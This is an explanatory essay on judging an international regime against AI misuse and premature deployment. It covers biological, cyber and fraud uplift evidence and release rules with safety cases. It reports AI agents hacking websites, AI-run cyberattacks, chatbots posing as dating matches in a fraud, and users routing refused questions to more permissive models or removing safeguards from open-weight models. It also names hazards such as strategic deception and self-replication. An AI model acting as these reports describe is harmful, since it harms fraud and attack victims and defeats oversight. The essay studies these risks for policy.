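# Judging whether a global response to AI misuse and premature deployment is adequate

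## Why a global response is proposed and what would make it adequate

States manage many shared dangers, including air pollution and nuclear weapons, through international regimes. A regime is the set of rules, institutions and procedures that states accept for an issue, with or without a treaty. Scientists, officials and some company leaders now want a regime for artificial intelligence (AI) that lets useful AI spread while limiting misuse and premature deployment. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious harm, as when a criminal group has a model find the weak points in a hospital's network. Premature deployment is putting a system to use, publicly or inside an organisation, before there is good evidence that it is safe enough for that use, even if nobody intends any harm.

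Concerns about misuse and premature deployment centre on frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time. Many proposals also aim for international stability, in which states have little reason to attack, escalate a crisis or abandon safety out of fear of one another.

Governments disagree about whether to build such a regime. In September 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. Hours later US President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The disagreement continued in November, when Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation,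 according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### The argument for common rules

The case for a regime runs roughly like this:

1. AI brings large benefits and can also do serious harm.
2. Some of that harm crosses borders.
3. Developers and states do not bear the full cost of the harm they risk, so they spend too little on preventing it.
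4. National rules alone therefore leave a gap.
5. So states should agree rules that admit mature uses of AI and hold back immature ones.

The case for a global response has to include AI's benefits, because if there were none, a ban would be enough. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, expect faster science, cures for diseases and higher productivity, and they think achieving these benefits requires cooperation as much as preventing the harms does. Markets will not bring AI tools to people who are offline, and according to figures they cite, 37 percent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91 percent in Europe. Among the harms, they single out weaponisation (an engineered pathogen, a cyberweapon against power grids) and the loss of human control over autonomous systems. They acknowledge that such extreme outcomes may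 seem unlikely and claim only that nobody can currently rule them out.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt much of this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts disastrously against the intent of its developer or user, a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show its true probability is zero. They accept that bioterrorists will probably find some use for language models, but say this makes bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk. Their arguments count much more against the risk of loss of control than against the risk of misuse, which could justify a global regime on its own.

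Whether harm crosses a border depends on the harm. When New York City's official chatbot told businesses to break the law, the damage stayed in New York. A pathogen would not stay anywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that accidents from careless adoption fall "primarily locally", so that governments have no straightforward reason to compete in laxity. Their analogy is nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not reactors, because the people who lived near a bad reactor would suffer for it. (They set military AI aside, and they count cyberattacks on other countries as misuse rather than accident.)

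The reactor analogy has become less apt in one respect, because software agents that carry out tasks over the internet are not tied to a place as a reactor is. According to *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), an AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News, bots belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, hacked into websites that included an Australian government portal, and other laboratories then reported similar incidents. These were accidents, and at least one affected another country. Reactor accidents were never purely local either, since fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe. Still, many AI harms stay within one country, and a global regime should not cover those.

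Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it an externality. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on further testing before releasing a model, and the testing would cut the expected harm by $50 million. If the company would bear only $5 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it saves money by skipping the tests. Its government can correct this if enough of the harm would fall within the country. A government that cares only about its own citizens still gains by requiring the tests if $20 million of the harm would fall on them. But it doesn't gain if they would bear only $8 million and people abroad, who have no say in the decision, would bear the other $42 million. The company then skips the tests, and the world ends up $40 million worse off.

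For companies, at least, history supports the premise, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree. Garment factories, steamboats and mines had races to the bottom on safety because firms could push the costs onto workers and customers, and the races ended once regulation made the firms pay. Self-driving cars have gone better. Waymo, the most cautious of the four companies that Narayanan and Kapoor compare, also leads the field, while Cruise lost a licence and then its business. The opposite happened with social media because hardly anyone could trace a particular harm to a particular feed. Developers therefore escape the consequences of harm more easily when it is hard to trace, and in this respect misuse by a stranger with a downloaded model looks more like social media than a car crash.

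Between states, the same problem is called a global public goods problem. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues define a public good as one that people can use without leaving less for others and from which nobody can be excluded. A stable climate meets this definition. Ocean fish do not, because each catch leaves fewer, and neither does a satellite network, because its owner can lock people out. A low risk of AI catastrophe fits the definition well. Every state would benefit from it whether or not it had paid, so each has a reason to free-ride by leaving the cost to others, and total spending falls short.

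The case for a global response needs two qualifications. First, a few great powers may form what Blomquist and colleagues, borrowing from the economist Mancur Olson, call a "privileged group", whose members have so much at stake that they would supply the public good even if nobody else helped. If the United States expected to suffer most of the damage from its own models, it would restrain them without a treaty. Second, safety research can also advance AI capabilities, so a state that shares its safety research may give away capabilities too. This makes safety know-how riskier to share than a vaccine recipe.

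National rules leave a gap, which is larger in some countries than in others. A state can regulate its own developers but not foreign ones, so its hospitals and water plants stay exposed to whatever foreign developers release.

The step from the gap to common rules is the weakest in the argument. The existence of a gap does not show that states can agree on rules to fill it, that those rules would do less harm than the gap, or what "mature" means. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose tiers in response: no international rules for low-risk AI, which would include most AI; licences under common standards for higher-risk AI; development of very high-risk AI only inside a joint international laboratory; and a ban on AI that poses an extreme risk until sufficient safety measures exist.

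### Objections to a global regime

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that national law and resilience would work better than a global response. Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, the attempt to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They point out that a model writing a persuasive email has no way to detect whether the email is marketing or fraud, so the useful defences apply after the model has produced its output, such as spam filters, browser warnings and, in biology, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so a government that relied on restriction would have to use increasingly harsh measures. It would also be poorly prepared if someone leaked a model.

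They made the point more precisely a year later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Nuclear controls work, to the extent they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and AI has no such bottleneck. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, trail the best closed models by months, so in their view restriction can achieve a delay of a few months at most.

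A few extra months can be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time, and that limits on access might help in the short run. They also argue for resilience, which governments have mostly not built. They call the US government's record on it underwhelming, and list schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems that remain under-defended.

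The value of restricting AI depends on how quickly defence catches up with attack in each field. Delay helps most where defenders lag by a little and then catch up, as when engineers patch a flaw in software. Where defence would lag for many years, a few months' delay changes little, and only lasting restriction would help, which is the burdensome and intrusive kind that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Where defenders gain more than attackers from the start, restriction does net harm. Someone who accepts this could still want a global regime, but a narrower one than its keenest supporters propose, with early warning and shared testing among its main functions. Narayanan and Kapoor include international cooperation among the measures that help whatever AI turns out to be.

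US President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", as quoted by Hürriyet Daily News. AFP gives his standing reason as a fear that wide-reaching rules could hold the country back in its race with China. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports the same speech with "robust" in place of "globalist". The difference matters because a government can impose strict national rules while opposing global ones, but hardly while opposing robust ones. In the same remarks, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management.

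A country loses ground if it restrains itself and its rival does not. If both accept the same rule, both slow down, and the objection then rests on an expectation that the other side will cheat. The answer therefore depends on verification, which means collecting and checking evidence that a party is keeping a rule. But even a rule that everyone keeps can shift the balance, because a cap on the most advanced systems gives the country in second place time to catch up. No general argument answers this harder worry, so the leader has to judge whether the safety is worth losing some of its lead.

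Narayanan and Kapoor call regulation versus innovation a false trade-off, and cite the US law of 2000 that gave electronic signatures legal force and the drone rules of 2016 that brought a surge in registered aircraft. Those rules cleared up legal doubt, but a rule that delays a frontier model would be expensive for its developer. Washington does not object to cross-border controls in principle. Business Standard reported that, days before the Shenzhen speech, the United States moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips.

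The remaining objection is that a world regulator would itself be dangerous, because whoever decides which AI systems may exist holds great power over everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a world that depends on a handful of approved models to be fragile, just as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many machines ran the same software. In a later essay, they cite the history of encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed backdoors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption went on to make online banking possible. If a global body made the same mistake, fewer courts could overrule it, and no country would be outside its reach to show that the banned technology was harmless.

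Supporters reply that a regime need not be a regulator. In Venice in 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed a looser design. Gardels prints their statement in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Developers would show their own national authorities that a system does not cross agreed red lines. States would recognise one another's frameworks, and an international body would bring the authorities together and eventually audit the national rules. This design leaves most power where it already is. The objection still applies almost fully to the joint laboratory that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose, because the laboratory would hold a monopoly on the world's most dangerous research.

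### Three standards of adequacy

If states build a regime anyway, they will need a way to judge whether it is good enough. The longest experience with such judgments comes from environmental treaties. In *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003), Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal separate two questions that people often confuse: whether a regime makes a difference and whether it solves the problem. A regime can make a large difference and still leave a severe problem.

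The lowest standard asks only that the world be better off than it would have been without the regime. A more demanding one asks how much of the achievable improvement the regime delivered. Helm and Sprinz, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000), turned this into a score. They wrote it in terms of cuts in emissions, but it comes to the same number in terms of harm:

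$$E = \frac{H_{\text{none}} - H_{\text{actual}}}{H_{\text{none}} - H_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $H_{\text{none}}$ is the harm that would occur with no regime, $H_{\text{actual}}$ is the harm that does occur, and $H_{\text{best}}$ is the harm that would occur under the best achievable regime. A score of 0 means the regime did not reduce harm, and a score of 1 means it reduced harm as much as the best achievable regime would.

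In another example with invented figures, the world would see 100 serious AI incidents a year without a regime, 60 with it, and 20 with the best achievable regime. The score is (100 − 60) / (100 − 20) = 40/80 = 0.5. The regime is better than nothing and achieves half of the possible reduction in incidents.

A third standard sets an absolute ceiling on risk, whatever would have happened without the regime. If the world can tolerate at most 30 incidents a year, the regime above fails, and it would need a score of 70/80, or 0.875, to pass. A regime can also meet the ceiling while contributing very little. If there would have been 28 incidents without a regime and 27 with it, the total would be below 30, but the regime would have prevented only one incident.

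Helm and Sprinz applied their score to two European agreements against acid rain. For sulphur dioxide, they had teams in ten countries ask officials, environmental groups and academics how far governments would have cut emissions on their own between 1980 and 1993. They also asked a specialist on the regime. The answers averaged 41 percent for Europe as a whole, and actual cuts came to 49 percent. The best result for all countries jointly was 62 percent, according to a model that weighed the cost of cleaner air against the damage from dirty air. The score was 0.39 for sulphur dioxide and 0.31 for nitrogen oxides.

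The weak point is the guess about what would have happened without a regime. The guess is necessary because a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Helm and Sprinz (1999) noted in an earlier version of the study that the collapse of Eastern European economies might account for the fall in emissions there. But the score is sensitive to this guess. In the AI example, it drops from 0.5 to 0.2 if the true no-regime figure was 70 incidents rather than 100, and rises to about 0.69 if it was 150. The estimate of the best achievable result is hardly more certain. The sulphur score fell from 0.39 to 0.24 when Helm and Sprinz assumed that damage grows in proportion to pollution rather than with its square.

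Oran Young, a leading scholar of regimes, pressed both of these points and added that the score ignores side effects, so a regime could score well while doing more harm than good. Hovi and colleagues concede part of this but answer that every theory in political science leaves something out. Ignoring side effects is a serious problem for AI, because a regime that reached 20 incidents by keeping useful medical systems off the market would get a perfect score of 1. The score therefore has to be paired with some account of the benefits lost.

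The ceiling has a precedent in acid rain policy, where European governments defined "critical loads", levels of exposure below which, on present knowledge, significant harm to sensitive parts of the environment does not occur. Helm and Sprinz chose not to use them as the measure of a perfect regime, because getting under a ceiling can cost more than it is worth. They give the example of a worldwide defence against asteroids, which most people would like but few would pay for. The case for a ceiling is stronger where the harm is irreversible, because a better average later cannot make up for it.

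Counting incidents, however, is a poor way to judge a regime meant to prevent rare catastrophes. Say the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent a year without the regime and 1 percent with it. Over ten years, the chance is about 18 percent without it and 10 percent with it, a large enough difference to justify a treaty. But in both cases, the most likely outcome is ten years without a catastrophe. Evaluators therefore have to measure something earlier in the causal chain, as Helm and Sprinz did when they measured emissions instead of dying lakes. For AI, that might be the share of frontier models that outsiders test before release, or the number of laboratories that follow an agreed rule.

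Compliance is the easiest of these things to measure, but it can badly mislead, because high compliance may only show that governments asked little of one another. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) were answering scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. They describe a school board member who wants to show that cutting music budgets does no harm. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, which has cut its music budget, and in a rival district that has not, and finds about equally few in both. But the orchestras in her district have probably switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

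Downs and colleagues argue that what matters is depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. For example, the acid rain agreement required a 30 percent cut in sulphur by 1993, but experts estimated that Europe as a whole would have cut 41 percent with no agreement.

Deeper agreements are also harder to enforce. In the model that Downs and colleagues use, two countries would each charge a tariff of 100 percent if they had no treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Downs and colleagues don't object to shallow agreements, but they do object to treating them as proof that deep ones will need no enforcement. An AI agreement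 that requires every company to publish a safety policy could reach full compliance without changing any release date.

### Seven criteria

Until someone can estimate the terms of the score for AI, anyone judging a regime has to look at the parts that would produce its effect. Several groups have listed such parts. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* lists seven building blocks: red lines, common safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency plans, benefit sharing, means of securing compliance, and institutions to run the regime. It drew partly on Cass-Beggs and colleagues, who propose a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, the joint laboratory, and a mechanism for settling disputes. The Venice statement calls for emergency preparedness, a safety assurance framework, and independent research on safety and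 verification.

These are mostly lists of things to build, and a regime could have all of them on paper and still be shallow. The seven criteria below turn the lists into questions about a regime's effects. No single source sets out the criteria in this form, and they give more weight to stability and participation than the lists do.

- Coverage: do the rules reach the misuse and the systems that can do serious harm across borders, and leave the rest alone?
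- Release rule: does a developer have to show good evidence of safety before use, and can a system that meets the test go ahead?
- Stability: do the rules give states less reason to fear, race or attack one another?
- Participation: do the states whose absence would defeat the rules take part, and do they get enough from them to stay?
- Verification: can the parties find out in time whether the others are keeping the rules?
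- Response: do violations and emergencies bring action that is quick enough and strong enough to matter?
- Accountable adaptation: can the rules change as fast as the technology does, in the hands of people who answer to someone for them?

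## Deciding which kinds of misuse the rules must prevent

International agreements take years to negotiate and cost a lot to run, so states should save them for misuse that national police and courts cannot handle. Dennis (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, names four pressures that push AI governance up to the international level. Harm spills over borders, companies can move to wherever the rules are laxest, some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and national rules have to work together. For misuse in particular, it also matters how bad the harm is and how much AI has to do with it. A test built on these concerns has four parts:

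- Severity: how much harm could one attack do?
- Reach: can the attacker or the harm cross borders, beyond the power of the victims' own government?
- Reversibility: can anyone repair the damage afterwards?
- Uplift: how much does AI add to what the attacker could have done anyway?

A harm's severity and reach show whether other countries have a stake in preventing it. Reversibility affects how much evidence governments should demand before acting, since they can let a repairable harm grow for a while. Uplift, the help AI gives an attacker beyond what other tools offer, shows whether rules about AI are the right remedy. If an attacker would do just as well with a search engine, governments should regulate pathogens or banks rather than the model.

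This is narrower than most lists of red lines. According to the Future of Life Institute, leading American and Chinese scientists agree on a list that includes help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. But most deception and cyberattacks are ordinary crimes, and a treaty that covered them all would be very hard to enforce.

### Biological and chemical weapons

A pathogen that spreads from person to person clearly passes the first three parts of the test. It could kill people in every country, and nobody could recall it. The dispute is about uplift, meaning how much AI would add to what someone could already do without it.

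*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a working laboratory of whether AI helps novices do biology lab work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of the time with the safety filters off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

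So few people finished that this comparison is weak evidence. When the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range was 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The effect is much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

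One explanation for the gap between the two trials is tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and can't be learned from a text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a reason to doubt that this explains the whole gap. They re-examined the laboratory notebooks for one task in the 2025 trial. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having picked the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested poor practical skill. In fact, only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, and the models had often given wrong advice. The success rate among those 29 was 41 percent, compared with 21 percent on the original count. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the 2025 result may understate what a novice could do now.

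Earlier trials add little evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several with 30 participants or fewer, most of which found no significant uplift, and one that estimated uplift at 2.53 times for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Novices may also be the wrong people to study. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with basic university training in biology may gain more because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

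The fullest official assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. According to Inside Privacy, the report finds that AI can lower barriers to making biological and chemical weapons, but that the effect on real-world risk remains very uncertain. Some of this uncertainty will last. ASIS International notes from the same report that researchers who study how AI could help people make such weapons risk breaking security laws or treaties, and that much of the relevant data is secret.

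A regime should already cover AI help with pathogens that could cause a pandemic, even at an uplift of 1.4. Evidence this weak would justify waiting if the misuse were an ordinary crime, but stronger evidence here might come only from an actual pandemic. The case for covering chemical weapons is less clear, because they can kill many people but do not spread from one victim to the next, and the country attacked bears most of the harm. The best argument for including them is that nearly all states have already banned them by treaty, so a rule against AI help would only extend an existing commitment.

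States may also misuse AI, and national police can do nothing about that. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of scientists using its Claude models for research that could also serve a biological weapons programme. Several had links to state or military institutions. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm, but Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, spoke of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

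The same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, so the evidence can fit either purpose. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but governments have to rely mostly on deterrence against a state programme, according to a policy analysis covered in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026).

### Cyberattack

Cyberattacks range from stealing a password to causing a blackout. Most cause damage that the victims can repair, but an attack on hospitals or widely used software could cause severe harm in many places at once.

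Evidence of how much AI helps attackers changed quickly in 2026. According to TechInformed, the international assessment in February held that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks without human help. By September, Anthropic reported that in most of the operations it had disrupted, AI had carried out or coordinated the attack directly, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work when criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they show what attackers can now do but are weak evidence of how often they do it.

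AI also finds flaws in software, which helps attackers or defenders, depending on who finds them first. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent.

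Even at a steady 1.4 percent, the number of flaws that attackers exploit rises with the total, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,400 of 100,222. Google's researchers count far fewer exploited flaws, presumably because they use a narrower definition, but their count is rising too. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that they found 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers also think attackers may be using AI to study published fixes and then attack organisations that have not yet installed them.

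Still, defenders seem to be gaining more for now. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had exploited only 1 percent of the flaws AI discovered. A VulnCheck researcher told Poireault that AI was so far helping more to find flaws than to exploit them.

A regime should cover AI that can enable attacks on critical services or widely shared software, and leave ordinary computer break-ins to the police. This distinction is harder to apply to a model than to state, because much of the skill needed to break into a power company would also work on a dentist's office. Rules about that skill will affect both.

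### Fraud and manipulation

Fraud crosses borders easily. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio was running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as most of the matches. Over two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages. Sending that many by hand would take about 350 people, each writing one message a minute for eight hours a day.

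AI does help scammers, and nearly all of that help is in scale. But each loss is limited, banks can sometimes recover the money, and police, payment companies and app stores already know the useful remedies. In August, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that ran romance and investment frauds, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Shutting down such an operation takes cooperation between police forces, and a treaty on AI models would contribute little.

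AI has so far been less useful for political manipulation. A Russian campaign built around a fake think tank in Israel was elaborate but appears to have reached relatively small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The operators of another Russian campaign used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). However, an Iranian operation described in the same source placed almost 100 articles under false names.

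Governments and companies should warn one another about such campaigns, but these campaigns do not yet justify international limits on models. That could change if one swung an election, because an election result is hard to undo.

### Where misuse can be stopped

Suppose that 200 groups a year attempt some grave attack, and that AI raises their success rate from 0.5 percent to 1 percent. Successful attacks then rise from 1 a year to 2, so the uplift is 1 extra attack a year. That would be a disaster if the attack caused a pandemic, whereas one extra dating scam a year would hardly matter.

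Suppose the developers add safeguards that block 80 percent of the added help. The total falls from 2 to 1.2. But if half the attackers use an open-weight model without safeguards, their 100 attempts produce 1 success, the other 100 produce 0.6, and the total is 1.6. The safeguards now prevent half as many attacks, even though they work as well as before where they exist.

Safeguards have a mixed record in practice. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which used models from 2025, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. Newer filters seem stronger. Anthropic reports that they limited a researcher planning risky bird flu work to the company's weakest models. But in another case, when Claude refused questions, a reseller sent them to a competitor's more permissive model. The dating apps raised a different problem, because each conversation looked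 like harmless role-play and the fraud was visible only from outside the conversation.

Checked access gives the strongest abilities only to people who have shown who they are and why they need those abilities. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes how Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions in November 2026. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic argues that such programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier abilities in biology, since no filter can determine a scientist's intentions. By August, Anthropic had found no misuse of earlier Fable or Mythos models except one case of copying by distillation, but it was assessing its own product. Credentials can also mislead, as some of the scientists in Anthropic's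 five cases worked at credible institutions.

Publishing a model's weights is the only decision in this chain that a developer can't reverse. Citing the international assessment, IISD reports that users can remove the safeguards and that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. Defenders of publication answer that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds given what attackers can already get.

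Comparing a new model with an existing one is the right approach, but it is easy to do badly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by the developer Reflection, which tested whether its new model helped novices plan a biological weapon more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The trial involved no laboratory work and had no statistically significant result. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material help to novices, but a trial that small can't show this.

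Comparing each model only with the one before can also let risk build up. If each release adds 5 percent to the risk of the previous one, every developer can call its own increase small, but after ten releases the risk is 63 percent higher. A regime could avoid this by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as what a novice can do with the internet alone, and restricting publication only when a model adds more than an agreed amount to people's ability to cause the gravest harms. Even then, the restrictions may gain only a few months' delay.

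Controls on physical supplies work whichever model an attacker uses. Many biologists order DNA from companies that make it to the customer's sequence. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In the invented example, if screening stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the total would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, below the figure for a world without AI.

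However, an attacker can order from abroad, so screening is only as good as the laxest supplier. This makes it a natural subject for common rules. AI also threatens screening. In tests covered by *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents outperformed the median human expert at tasks that included evading it. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report: could AI + synthetic biology = bioweapons?*, finds gaps in American DNA screening and notes that Anthropic's blocks were voluntary.

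Better defences, such as vaccines, air filtration and quick software updates, limit the harm from attacks that all other measures fail to stop, including attacks by states and by people who never used an AI model.

### The cost to defenders and researchers

Every restriction on misuse also stops some legitimate work. In cybersecurity, it is hard to block attackers without slowing down the people who build defences, according to Inside Privacy's account of the international assessment. The same is true of biology. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

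Attackers are rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100,000 people ask a model advanced questions about biology and 10 of them mean harm. A filter that catches 90 percent of the attackers and wrongly blocks 2 percent of everyone else stops 9 attackers and about 2,000 honest people, more than 200 for each attacker stopped. That may be justified if the harm is a pandemic, but it clearly isn't if the harm is credit card fraud.

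In cybersecurity, the objection should usually be accepted, because defenders currently gain more from AI than attackers do. Giving defenders a short head start makes more sense there than imposing broad limits. In biology, the objection is a reason to restrict only work that could make a pathogen more dangerous or easier to spread, and to give vetted researchers access.

Checked access also shuts out some honest people. If three quarters of the 2,000 honest people in the example qualified, 500 would be shut out, and they would tend to be students, independent researchers and scientists in countries where the company offers no service. Checked access also hurts open science, because outsiders cannot fully verify a result that depends on a model they are not allowed to use.

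## Deciding when an AI system is ready for use

Unlike rules against misuse, rules against premature deployment have to work on developers and customers who honestly believe their system is fine. The usual remedy is a release rule, which allows a system to go into use only once its developer has produced specified evidence.

A release rule can let a system out too early, causing damage that more testing would have prevented, or hold back a system that is ready, leaving people without a diagnosis or a security fix they could have had. Officials have more reason to fear releasing a system too early, because the people it harms can be identified, while nobody can identify the patients a delayed system would have saved.

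### From a defined use to a decision

Finance provides a good example of a release decision from start to finish. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists financial services among the high-stakes settings for AI agents. Suppose a bank wants an agent to manage its cash. Each day the agent would forecast customer withdrawals, and it would sell some of the bank's bonds when cash runs low.

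The bank starts by defining the use: who supervises the agent, which accounts it can reach, and how much it can sell without a person's approval (say $50 million a day). The evidence at this step is a written description precise enough for an outsider to tell when the bank departs from it. Evidence that a model is harmless as a chatbot is of little use in judging whether it should sell bonds. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every such use, so it has to justify the terms on which it offers the model, and the bank has to justify its own use of the model.

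Next, the bank lists the hazards, and it can start from published lists. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers cyberattack, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication, in which a model copies itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It uses capability thresholds called High and Critical, which are measured levels of ability at which stricter rules begin to apply. Neither list has a heading for an agent that sells bonds at the wrong moment, so the bank must add that hazard itself. It should also record why it left other hazards out, so that a reviewer can tell deliberate omissions from oversights.

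The bank would then have to test what the agent can do, what it tends to do, and whether the limits on it hold. It would replay bad days, such as 9 March 2023, when customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion. It would also need many runs. If an agent gets through 300 independent runs without a failure, the bank can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, and an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day could still get nearly 10 of them wrong. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs. AISI found that agents' measured capability changes when testers raise the cap on how much computing the agents can use, so a test with a low cap may miss what the same model can do for a user who allows it more.

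After its own tests, the developer or the bank needs an independent evaluation by people who neither work for the developer nor depend on it for the result. Such evaluations are still rare. Most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Evaluators should report how much access and time they had, since finding no problems after three days on a restricted version is much weaker evidence than finding none after two months on the full model. Some developers now improve access by letting outside assessors work inside the company.

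The safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument may be that the system cannot do the harm, or that safeguards would prevent it. AISI has published a template for arguing inability and an example that relies on safeguards. Inability gets harder to argue as models improve. For the bank, the main claim is that the agent will not leave it short of cash. Three claims might support this: that the agent forecasts at least as well as the staff do, that the $50 million limit holds even when the agent tries to exceed it, and that a person can take over within ten minutes. The claim about the limit is the most valuable because it can be true however the agent behaves.

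Critics of safety cases object that the people who write them want to conclude that the system is safe. A British inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the work as paperwork. The objection is a good reason to assign someone to attack the case, and to set the passing standard before anyone sees the results. It is a weaker reason to do without a safety case, because a developer with no written argument still relies on an unwritten one, which outsiders cannot examine.

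Finally, someone decides whether the system is ready for use, preferably someone outside the team that built it. They can approve it, approve it with tighter limits, refuse it, or ask for more testing. To choose well, they need both the safety case and an estimate of the downsides of delay.

### How long to wait

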